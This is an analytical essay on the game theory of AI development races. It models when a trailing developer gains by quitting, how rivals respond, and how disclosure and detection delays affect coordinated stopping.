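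How much the survivors slow down depends on what the leaver's customers do. Suppose again that each lab's existing business is worth 100 and the prize 300. If the customers split evenly between the other two labs and stay there, each lab has a business worth 150 and more to lose in a catastrophe. The survivors then cut their research shares to about 20 percent, and the risk falls to about 48 percent, compared with 55 percent if the customers had vanished. But if the customers wait to see who wins, the prize grows to 400. The survivors' hurdle is then 8.25 percent, the same as before the exit, so they don't slow down and the risk stays at 60 percent.

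The effect of an exit also depends on which competitor hires the staff, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A trailing developer's engineers may have less to teach the leader than they would a firm further back, which could use them to catch up. If they helped the only remaining rival close a one-year gap, the leader's gain from each month saved would rise from about 1.5 to 2.25 percent of its expected payoff, giving it more reason to race. Engineers who joined the leader would reduce that pressure but also help the leader reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

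Under frontier-only risk, reaching those capabilities sooner does not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. If disaster strikes when the technology crosses a fixed threshold, as in *Racing to Ruin*, the total risk depends on where the leader stops. A leader that moves twice as fast crosses the same thresholds in half the time. The extra speed is harmful if people could have used the lost time to make the next threshold safer.

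## Whether a trailing developer gains by quitting

An exit can make everyone safer and still leave the developer that quits worse off. A trailing developer gains by quitting only if it can expect more from leaving the race to its rivals than from staying in. Let W be the value of winning to this developer and R, as before, the value of a rival's win, with a catastrophe worth 0. Let p be the developer's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens, and C what it would still have to spend to finish. C excludes money already spent, because quitting would not recover it. Suppose at first that the other developers carry on unchanged.

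### When only the winner is dangerous

If the winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability d, whoever wins, then staying in the race is worth

(1 − d)(pW + (1 − p)R) − C

and quitting is worth (1 − d)R. The developer therefore quits if

p(1 − d)(W − R) < C.

The left-hand side is the developer's stake in the contest. With W = 1, R = 0.5, a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent danger, the stake is 0.09, so the developer quits if finishing would cost more than 9 percent of the value of winning. At a 50 percent danger, that threshold falls to 5 percent. Shared danger shrinks the stake because winning is worth less when a catastrophe might leave nobody to benefit. But danger alone never makes quitting attractive. If staying cost nothing, the developer would stay even at a danger of 99 percent, since a catastrophe would be just as likely if it quit.

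This changes if the trailing developer knows that its own system would be the more dangerous one. With no costs, it then quits if its chance of building a safe system times W is less than the leader's chance times R. In the earlier example, where the leader's system carried a 10 percent risk and the trailing developer's 20 percent, it would quit only if R were above 0.89. At an R of 0.5, its own system would need a risk above 55 percent before it would quit.

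### When its own work is dangerous

Under every-contestant risk, a developer that leaves also removes the chance of destroying R by its own accident. Suppose the race lasts a fixed time, staying costs nothing, the developer's own cumulative hazard is H and the others' is H₁. Staying is worth e^(−H₁ − H)(pW + (1 − p)R), and quitting is worth e^(−H₁)R. The factor e^(−H₁) appears in both and cancels, so the developer quits if

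p < (e^H − 1)R/(W − R).

The table shows the chance of winning below which a developer quits, with W = 1.

| Developer's own hazard H | R = 0.1 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 5.1% | 46% |
| 0.20 | 2.5% | 22% | Always quits |

R, the value a developer places on its rival winning, has a large effect on whether it quits because it enters the decision twice. A developer with a high R gains less by beating its rival and loses more if an accident prevents the rival's success. A developer that sees a rival's win as no better than a catastrophe has an R of zero and never quits, no matter how poor its chances or how dangerous its work.

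The threshold is hard for most serious contenders to meet. In Gan's model, a lab a year behind its only rival has about a 29 percent chance of winning. With an H of 0.05, the lab would quit only if it valued the rival's win at 0.85 or more.

If the first success ends the race, a developer's exit also gives the others more time to cause an accident. The slow rival in the earlier example, with an accident rate of 0.02 a year and a success rate of 0.05, would quit only if R were above 0.79. If its success rate were 0.004, an R of 0.18 would be enough, because the rival would be giving up very little.

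Frontier-only risk gives a trailing developer the weakest reason to quit, because its participation matters only if it overtakes the leader. If overtaking means winning but adds a cumulative hazard h, the developer quits only if e^(−h)W is less than R. For an h of 0.05, R would have to exceed about 0.95W. This condition doesn't depend on the chance of overtaking, so if it isn't met and there are no costs, even a developer with little chance of overtaking stays in the race.

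### Why too few developers quit

An outsider who doesn't care who wins would want a developer to quit whenever this made a catastrophe less likely. For four examples, the table compares that preference with the developer's own interest. The trailing developer wins 20 percent of all races in the first row and 20 percent of the races that end safely in the other three. All four examples assume that staying in the race costs nothing and that the leader doesn't respond if the trailing developer quits.

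| Example | Risk before and after exit | R above which the developer quits |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-only, trailing system twice as risky | 12% to 10% | 0.89 |
| Every-contestant, fixed length, hazards of 0.10 and 0.05 | 13.9% to 9.5% | 0.80 |
| Every-contestant, first success ends the race | 13.8% to 9.1% | 0.79 |
| Frontier-only, trailing developer might overtake | 10.4% to 9.5% | 0.95 |

In every row, the outsider wants the trailing developer to quit, but a trailing developer that values a rival's win at 0.5 (R = 0.5) would refuse. In the second row, staying is worth 0.52 to it and quitting is worth 0.45. If the leader also values a rival's win at 0.5, the exit would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.77 to 0.90. The leader would gain 0.13 and the trailing developer would lose 0.07, so the leader could compensate it for quitting and still be better off.

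Part of what a developer wins is its rival's loss, so an outsider doesn't count it as a gain. The developer also doesn't count most of the harm from a catastrophe, because that harm falls on other people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares several powers taking such a gamble to Russian roulette on a global scale. If five powers each independently accepted a 10 percent risk, the chance of a catastrophe would be 41 percent, a higher risk than any of them had accepted.

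A developer may stay in the race even if it wishes the technology would never arrive. In the earlier simplified version of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each of five equal firms could expect −4 from the arrival of AGI. If a firm's exit left the danger unchanged, that firm could expect −20, because it would still face a 20 percent chance of losing 100 but have no chance of the prize.

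One developer's exit can also discourage others from quitting. Suppose a leader has an 85 percent chance of winning and three trailing developers have 5 percent each, with an H of 0.05 and an R of 0.5. All three are just below the threshold of 5.1 percent. If one quits and the others share its chances in proportion to their own, the remaining two rise to 5.3 percent and would rather stay, so each of the three would prefer that another quit first.

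Costs can instead drive out a developer that outsiders would want to keep in the race. If the trailing developer's system carried a 5 percent risk and the leader's 10 percent, its exit would make a catastrophe more likely. Yet with a 20 percent chance of winning and an R of 0.5, it would quit if finishing would cost more than a tenth of the prize.

These conditions are easier to meet if the leader responds by taking more care. In the two-team example from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the second team gets 0.2 by staying and 0.5 by leaving for good, so a believable exit benefits it. The effect is smaller with Gan's figures, which are an existing business worth 100, a prize worth 300 and a 75 percent risk. A lab that could quit and keep its business would do so if its chance of the prize were below about 20 percent, or below about 27 percent if its two rivals slowed down as the model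 predicts. Gan's labs are equals, each with a one-in-three chance, so they would stay in either case, though by a small margin.

### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Many people expect a sufficiently terrible danger to deter a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first released in December 2025, argues that it does not. In his model, two players are both able to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, takes a prize worth V. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

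First: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares being first with being second. The player prefers to be first whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. Going first beats going second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. With a prize of 20, going first is worth −14, which is better than the −20 from going second but worse than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The region grows with the cost of a catastrophe. If that cost were 1,000, the upper threshold would rise to 262.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5.

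A planner who counted both players' losses would wait for a prize worth 62.5. Even that threshold is too low for the world as a whole, because Tan's planner ignores everyone outside the race.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out if the danger is the same whoever deploys and a player that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway. This is the case of winner-only risk with equal danger. Tan's lower threshold is the earlier condition for quitting, p(1 − d)(W − R) < C, applied to a player that is sure to win if it acts. The probability of catastrophe, however, does not cancel completely. If the chance of a safe system fell from 80 to 40 percent, the prize would have to be worth 25 rather than 12.5 to justify going first, because half as many attempts would succeed.

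Tan contrasts this with the Cold War, in which a country that refrained from a nuclear first strike could expect to survive as long as its enemy refrained too. A country deciding whether to strike therefore had to count the damage a war would do. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 37.5 rather than 12.5.

If each developer adds its own danger, only the danger from its rivals still cancels, because quitting removes the danger from its own work but not from theirs. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −D. By the earlier formula, a developer that adds a cumulative hazard of 0.05 quits if its chance of winning is below 5 percent when D is 100, and below 51 percent when D is 1,000. When D is 2,000, it quits even if it is certain to win.

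Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, because people would only raise their estimate of D. Under every-contestant risk, however, a higher D would itself make quitting more attractive, and so would learning that accidents are more likely. At an R of 0.5, a developer that discovered its own hazard was 0.10 rather than 0.05 would quit if its chance of winning were below about 10.5 percent, instead of about 5 percent.

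Even under winner-only risk, the size of the catastrophe matters again if a developer believes that its rival is more or less safe than itself. Tan considers a developer that thinks itself safer. In the example above, a developer that gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 75 percent is willing to go first for a prize of only 6.25, and a worse catastrophe makes it more willing. He sees this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. An article in TIME describes the same fear, that if a safer lab pauses, the future might belong to a more reckless one.

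By the same formula, a developer that gave its rival an 85 percent chance of being safe would need a prize of 18.75 to race, and a worse catastrophe would make it more reluctant to do so. A trailing developer that has rushed to catch up may well be less safe than its rival, but it would have to admit this to see quitting as the safer choice. If every developer believes it is the safest, at most one is right, and none thinks that quitting would improve safety.

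Neither player in the model is behind, since both could deploy at any moment. But Tan considers what would happen if players could monitor each other. A leader that knew its rival was years from deploying would have time to be careful, but a trailing player that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system first.

### When a trailing state gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* works out when a laggard would do this. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up in each period. At the top level, it can use the technology without risk. At the middle level, it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker, safer version that it understands better. At the bottom level, it can only wait or use the one version it can build, which it has barely mastered.

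A simplified calculation shows what the laggard weighs. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. A single attempt to use the technology early has a chance w of winning and a chance δ of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. Winning would gain it 1 − R, and a disaster would cost it R. The gamble pays if

w(1 − R) > δR.

With a 40 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, a trailing developer gambles if R is below 0.8, which is true of most rivals that aren't friends. If its chance of winning is only 5 percent, it gambles if R is below a third. At 1 percent, R must be below 0.09, so the developer would have to regard losing as almost as bad as the disaster. A moderately hostile state therefore gambles only if it is slightly behind, and the further behind a state is, the more hostile it must be before it gambles. The paper gives Britain as an example of a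 state that would be unlikely to take risks to catch up with the United States, and Russia as one that might.

The full model gives similar results. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, R is 0.7, and half of all attempts at the bottom level end the race, either in victory or in disaster. Under the simple rule, the laggard should hold back once the chance of disaster exceeds 15 percent. In the full model, that threshold is about 17 percent, and above about 20 percent the leader can wait as well.

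A leader facing a desperate laggard may also take more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster, which makes the laggard's exit more valuable. In this model, if no other state remained in the race, the leader could wait until it had mastered the technology, and the danger would disappear. However, the laggard is unwilling to leave because of the same hostility that makes its exit so useful.

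In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states learn at no cost, so a laggard that holds back has not quit the race and may deploy later. The paper discusses races in which a laggard can give up but does not model them. It predicts that effort and corner-cutting will be highest around the point where the laggard gives up. If so, a developer may be most dangerous shortly before it would have quit anyway.

### How players behaved when they fell behind

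*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, tested some of this reasoning on people. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, players chose safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

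Unsafe choices raised the winner's chance of a setback that wiped out its earnings. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 percent, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Players in the 10 percent group, which was added later, took more risks than those in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the signs of the regression coefficients support this reading. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

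The clearest result was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of playing unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind matters is much weaker, for the reasons given earlier. A simpler regression assumes that a player's position has the same effect whatever both players have just done. In that regression, players who were further ahead took slightly more risks, but this was not significant at the usual level.

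The game's rules may also explain the players' behavior, with little role for fear of falling behind. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round at no risk. A trailing developer facing a shared catastrophe has no such protection, so it might behave more carefully than these players did.

Players also could not leave the race, so the experiment doesn't show who would have quit. A version with a shared disaster and an option to withdraw would be a much better test, particularly if it varied how much a player received when the other won.

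### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

If a race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, writing that any treaty on superintelligence would be unstable because either side could break out and win. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI, since a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence and using it might be the same act.

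*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, from August 2026, replies that the answer depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, a catastrophe −9, and neither side building 0. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent, a side that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. It would break an agreement to stop, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 15 percent, building alone is worth −0.5, and each side would rather keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so. The threshold between the two cases is 10 percent. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent.

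Game theorists call the second kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. The essay's conclusion is not new. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had called the race a trust dilemma, arguing that the reasons for the United States to race to superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, says that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. According to Tan, even Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first.

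The distinction matters less, though, for a developer thinking of quitting alone, because even in a stag hunt each side has a reason to stop only if the other stops too. In the example with a 15 percent danger, two evenly matched sides that both build can each expect −1.35. If only one stops, it can expect −2.2.

If a loser's unsafe AI can also cause the catastrophe, each side may do best to stop even if the other goes on, as the essay's author told a reader. Game theorists call this a harmony game. If each system independently carries a 15 percent risk and both sides build, the total risk is 28 percent and each side's expected payoff is −2.5, which is worse than the −2.2 from stopping alone. For two evenly matched sides, stopping becomes the better choice when each system's risk reaches about 11 percent. For a trailing side with a 20 percent chance of winning, the threshold is about 5 percent.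 The dispute over who produces the danger therefore matters more to a trailing developer than the dispute over the prisoner's dilemma.

Another reader questioned the payoffs, suggesting that winning might be as good as a catastrophe is bad, particularly for a leader who hopes that superintelligence will save him from ageing and death. In that case, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the danger reached 50 percent. The reader also suggested that losing might not be so bad, because a rival would probably share most of the loser's values. This doesn't affect where the prisoner's dilemma ends, as the essay's author pointed out, but it does affect a decision to quit alone. If losing were worth 0 instead of −1, the trailing side would stop at a risk of about 2 percent per system rather than 5 percent.

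*Against racing to AGI* (2025) responds to the objection that a developer's restraint achieves nothing if its opponent is racing anyway, since most of the danger will arise regardless. It argues that no opponent is certain to race and that opponents are much less likely to race if they see restraint. It also cites work that found no good evidence that China was pursuing a race to AGI, and warns that racing could provoke the competitor it was meant to beat. This was a judgement about states in mid-2025, and it is less help to a company whose competitors are already building. Grace accepts that the people involved say they are racing. The argument works for such a company only if quitting would persuade its competitors to slow down or stop.

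At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and build a model around the same difficulty. In their model, each firm continues whatever its rival does if the danger is low compared with the profits from going further, but if the danger is high, each prefers to stop if its rival also stops.

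The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may still fail to stop, because each suspects that the other might be a type that never will. If trust is low enough, both continue until the catastrophe, although both would have preferred to stop at once. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. A firm that quits proves that it was not the type its rival feared, but it gives up its place in the race.

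## How far behind and how late an exit still matters

A developer further behind gives up less by quitting, because it was less likely to win. But its exit may also remove less danger. If the most dangerous work comes near the end, a developer far enough behind may not reach it before another developer finishes.

### Distance from the leader

In Gan's illustrative scenario, each of three labs takes 18 months to climb the capability scale and adds 0.46 to the cumulative hazard. Three quarters of that hazard comes from the second half of the scale, which a lab crosses in only the last three months because AI speeds up the research. Suppose one lab follows the same path three months behind the other two, and all work stops when the leaders finish. The late lab is then about halfway up the scale and has added 0.12 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.46, or about a quarter as much.

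This rough arithmetic is not from Gan's paper, and it assumes the late lab's path is identical except for the delay. The table extends it to other delays. In Gan's equations, the halfway point falls about two days after month 15, so a three-month delay gives 0.11 rather than 0.12. The last column shows how much the risk would fall if the late lab quit at the start and the other two carried on as before.

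| Months behind | Hazard created by the time the leaders finish | Fall in total risk if the lab quits at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 14.7 points |
| 1 | 0.24 | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 0.11 | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 0.05 | 2.0 points |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.6 points |

Being even one month behind roughly halves the danger that a lab creates. This result depends on danger being concentrated at the end of the race, which Gan assumes rather than estimates. If danger built up evenly over the 18 months, a lab three months behind would have created a danger of 0.39 by the time the leaders finished, and its exit would matter almost as much as that of a lab level with the leaders.

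The answer also changes if the late lab carries on after the leaders finish, as every lab does in Gan's model. It then creates the full 0.46 of hazard however far behind it is, so its exit at the start lowers the risk by 14.7 points in every row. A lab three months behind would still have 0.35 of its hazard ahead of it when the leaders finished. If they had finished safely and their own danger had ended, the late lab would still have about a 29 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its exit at that point could still prevent most of the danger it poses, though it could hardly affect who finishes first.

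How far behind a lab must be before it would choose to quit also depends on whether losing labs carry on. By the earlier calculation with Gan's figures, a lab that could quit and keep its business would do so if its chance of winning the commercial prize were below about 20 percent. A lab behind two level rivals falls below that threshold when it is about nine and a half months behind, or about four months if it expects them to slow down after it leaves. But the calculation counts the full 0.46. If a lab a year behind would stop anyway when the leaders finished, quitting early would avoid so little danger that it would be worthwhile only if the lab's chance of overtaking them in time were below about half a percent.

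A late developer may also face less danger than the leaders did. In Gan's model, a year of safety research makes every later stage 64 percent less dangerous. If a lab a year behind could add the leaders' extra year of learning to its own, the hazard over its whole course of development would be about 0.16 instead of 0.46. The leaders would have to share what they learn, and the late lab would have to use it, which a developer in a hurry might not do.

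### When to leave

A trailing developer that stays in the race for another month keeps its chance of winning and serves as a backup if the leader goes bankrupt, reaches a technical dead end or has to stop on a government's orders. Early on, keeping this backup adds little risk because the work is not yet very dangerous. The case for leaving strengthens as the danger rises and the chance of winning falls.

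A developer can compare the two each month. Let s be its monthly chance of winning by staying, a the monthly hazard from its own work, and c the monthly cost. As before, W is the value of winning. Let Q be the value of leaving, which is R multiplied by the chance that the other developers avoid a catastrophe. Another month's work has a chance s of gaining W − Q and a chance a of destroying Q, so the developer should stay while

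s(W − Q) > aQ + c.

Without costs, the developer should leave once a/s, its accident-to-progress ratio, exceeds (W − Q)/Q. If winning (W) is worth twice as much as leaving (Q), it should leave when another month is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to win the race. With constant rates, this rule gives the same thresholds as the earlier examples in which the first success ended the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms follow a similar stopping rule.

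A lab's own hazard rate on Gan's path is about 0.3 percent a month after six months, 1.2 percent after twelve, 3.4 percent after fifteen and 12 percent after seventeen. Suppose a trailing lab has a steady 2 percent chance each month of taking a permanent lead, and that lead is worth 1 after allowing for the danger still ahead. If leaving is worth 0.5, the lab should leave about 13.6 months into its own course. If leaving is worth 0.9, it should leave after about three months, and if leaving is worth only 0.1, it should continue until the last three weeks. When leaving is worth 0.5, cutting the monthly chance of winning from 2 to 1 percent would bring the exit forward by about two months.

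Looking only one month ahead works when the developer's prospects get steadily worse. A developer with no chance of winning next month might still have a good chance next year, so it would have to count what this month's work adds to that chance. An outsider would also value the reserve differently, because it is useful to the public only if people want somebody to finish the technology soon and would trust this developer to do it.

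A later exit also gives the leader less time to respond. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, the later one firm quit, the further the other went before stopping.

The timing of an exit matters for another reason if *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right that corner-cutting peaks around the point where a laggard gives up. Persuading a developer that would quit anyway to leave before that peak could prevent more danger than the time saved would suggest. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, finds a similar pattern in a contest where players can make steady progress or take a gamble that might move them forward or set them back. The follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead, but before that it gambles, however poor the average return. In some cases the leader gambles too. The gambles in this contest endanger only the players' positions.

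### Danger that remains after an exit

An exit ends the risk from building more capable systems (the step hazard) but not the risk from systems already in use (the state hazard). Gan assumes that each accounts for half of the total risk on the full-speed path.

The lab that was three months behind when the leaders finished would add about 0.35 of cumulative hazard by completing its course. If it quits that day but keeps its existing systems running for another year, it adds about 0.13, provided it continues its safety research. If it also closes its safety team, learning is slower under Gan's assumptions and the lab adds about 0.16. These estimates depend on state and step hazard being equal at every stage. On that assumption, a developer could truthfully announce that it had quit and still create more than a third of the danger it would have created by finishing. It would have to switch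 its systems off to remove the remaining hazard.

A developer that pauses while danger is low could still serve as a reserve, taking over if the leader failed. A pause might therefore preserve much of the benefit of staying in the race without adding the danger of further progress. But the state hazard and some of the pressure on the leader would remain.

Lasting danger can also weaken the reasons to stop. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when both firms stop. In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if it instead continues forever at the level the most advanced technology has reached. A firm then values its profits by dividing them by r + λ, where r is the discount rate and λ is the permanent hazard rate. Two level firms should stop when

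percentage gain from the next step ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the amount by which the next step raises the permanent hazard.

Suppose r is 3 percent a year and the next step would raise profits by 10 percent but permanently add one percentage point to the yearly hazard. If the hazard is already 2 percent, a firm with a yearly profit of 1 is worth 1/0.05 = 20 if it stops and 1.1/0.06 = 18.3 if it takes the step, so it should stop. If the hazard is already 17 percent, the firm is worth 1/0.20 = 5 if it stops and 1.1/0.21 = 5.24 if it takes the step, so it should continue, because it has so little expected future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

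A severe but constant danger therefore gives firms no reason to stop, because they face it whatever they do, though a danger that grows with each step still can. In the market-share example, evenly matched firms gained at a rate of 0.8 and stopped at technology level 3.47. With lasting danger, the right-hand side of the rule can never exceed 0.4, so they would never stop. A lone firm whose rival had never advanced would stop at about 3.0, so an early exit could determine whether the race ends. Even after stopping, however, the firm would still be in serious danger, with a hazard rate of 0.66 per unit of time.

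By the same reasoning, a trailing developer has less reason to switch off a dangerous system when other systems are already very dangerous. If its system adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard and everyone else's systems add two, removing it raises the value of the future by 20 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent. If the others already add 17 points, the gain is only 5 percent. When the danger lasts, an exit is therefore most attractive before the existing systems have become very dangerous.

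### How developers learn that they are behind

A developer can apply these rules only if it knows roughly how far behind the leader it is. Companies and states often hide their progress, so a trailing developer may keep racing because it doesn't know how poor its chances are.

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) examines how information affects people racing to complete an innovation that might prove impossible. Contestants learn whether the project is feasible from their own work and from their competitors' progress. News that a rival has advanced encourages the others because the project looks more achievable, but it also tells them that they are behind, which can make them work less hard. The paper takes the perspective of a contest organiser who wants the innovation, so it treats lost effort as a drawback, but lost effort may be a benefit when each contestant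 adds to a shared danger.

Even a small visible lead might have this effect. *To Fight or to Give Up?* models two players who see each other's positions continuously and compete until a fixed deadline. They work hard when tied, but their effort collapses quickly once one of them gets ahead. Neither model includes a shared catastrophe, and a developer that has only just fallen behind might gamble rather than give up.

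Emery-Xu and colleagues include the catastrophe and find that disclosure can raise or lower its risk. Rivals compete less and take more care if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. The rules from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the better performer always wins, can be used to find the gap at which the effect reverses. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and enmity is 0.5. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. If both capabilities become public and the gap is 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.8, and the risk falls from 40 to 20 percent. If the gap is only 0.2, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 percent. Disclosure makes no difference at a gap of 0.3.

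People setting a general disclosure rule would not know in advance which gap it would reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues' high-enmity example averages over possible gaps, and in it public knowledge is safer when decisiveness (how reliably the better performer wins) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Historical cases illustrate the effects. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind but could catch up. President Eisenhower had given the speed of his own satellite programme low priority, but he now hurried it. After a failed attempt in December, the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, the size of the leaders' advantage is public. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build a bomb but accept peaceful nuclear technology under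 the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. North Korea, which is more hostile to its rivals, chose to build weapons despite being far behind.

South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. It built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting rivals to do the same. They treat this as a case of a small gap, but that description only loosely fits a country so far behind the United States and the Soviet Union. All these cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because each has other possible explanations. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, also had to consider how other countries would retaliate.

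The best time to disclose a gap may be early, before anyone knows exactly how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a rise in decisiveness, which makes it more dangerous for close rivals to discover how close they are. But an early gap is a weaker reason to quit, because a trailing developer can still hope to get lucky. A large gap that persists as the technology becomes better understood is a stronger reason to leave, and revealing it is also less likely to make rivals speed up.

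## Making an exit visible, lasting and worthwhile

A developer that is too far behind to win may still refuse to stop before its rival does. Whoever stops first loses ground to the other, and the danger continues until both stop. If each waits for the other, neither stops. An open and permanent exit by the trailing developer could end this deadlock if the leader notices it, believes it and has no other reason to keep going. The trailing developer also has to find leaving worthwhile.

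### Why each developer would rather stop second

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem in *Racing to Ruin* with a numerical example of two firms that start level. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 a year while it advances and shrinks at 0.25 a year while its rival advances. While either firm advances, the hazard rate is 1 a year, which gives a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. The firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh don't specify the unit of time, so the years are only an illustration.

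Suppose each firm now earns 1 a year. If both race, their profits grow at a net rate of 0.25, but a disaster will probably end them soon. If one stops and the other never does, the profits of the firm that stopped shrink and the danger continues. If both stop, profits stay at 1 and the danger ends. The three outcomes are worth

Both race forever: 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.25) = 1.18

Stopping while the rival never does: 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74

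Both stop now: 1/0.1 = 10

The firms would gain enormously by stopping together, but a firm that stops alone does worse than if it had kept racing. (The example breaks a condition that the paper states elsewhere, that the discount rate must exceed 0.25 here, but all three values are finite without it.)

When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the news takes a random time to arrive. If the average delay is more than 15 years, racing forever becomes an equilibrium because neither firm can gain by stopping first, although there is also an equilibrium in which they stop together. If the average delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

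An exit can be worthwhile with a delay of up to 15 years before the rival learns of it, even when a disaster would arrive after a year on average. With a 15-year delay, the rival learns of the exit before a disaster in only one case out of 16, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that this small chance is enough. Firms can tolerate slower news when the danger is greater, because they have less to gain from racing. At a hazard rate of 2 a year, the longest tolerable delay would be 35 years.

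Even when a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, it does better still if its rival stops first. If news of a stop takes a year on average to reach the rival, the firm that stops first has an expected value of 4.7, while its rival has 6.9 because it keeps improving its technology until it hears the news. If the news takes a month on average, the values are 9.1 and 9.6. Firms therefore gain less from holding out when news travels faster, and Fudenberg and Koh show that they then waste less time waiting for each other.

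The firms in this example start out even, so any lesson for a developer that is already behind is an inference. All three values in the example are proportional to a firm's current profit, so a trailing firm would earn less but face the same choice, with the same threshold of 15 years. The leader has an additional reason not to stop first if only the frontier is dangerous, because the trailing firm could then catch up without adding any risk. It would therefore be easier for the trailing firm to stop first and the leader to follow.

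### How much trust it takes to stop

A firm may hesitate even when news spreads quickly, because its rival might be the type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, which here means the rival stops when stopping is in its interest.

Rational firms can coordinate by both stopping at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster detection helps the firm that goes first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes an agreement to stop together harder to keep. A firm can break the agreement, watch whether its rival stops and then stop itself, and it has less to lose by doing this if it expects to find out quickly.

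The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example.

| Average time to detect an exit | Trust below which both always race | Trust above which racing forever becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The thresholds divide trust into three zones. Rational firms always race in the lowest zone, and in the middle zone they might either stop at once or race forever. In the highest zone, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. With a two-year delay and 50 percent trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 percent.

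Suppose a firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational. If exits take four years to detect, the firms could agree to stop together. If detection takes one or two years, they always race, because they can check on each other quickly enough to undermine an agreed stop but not quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. If it takes a month, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring could therefore do harm before it does good, though only over a narrow range of trust.

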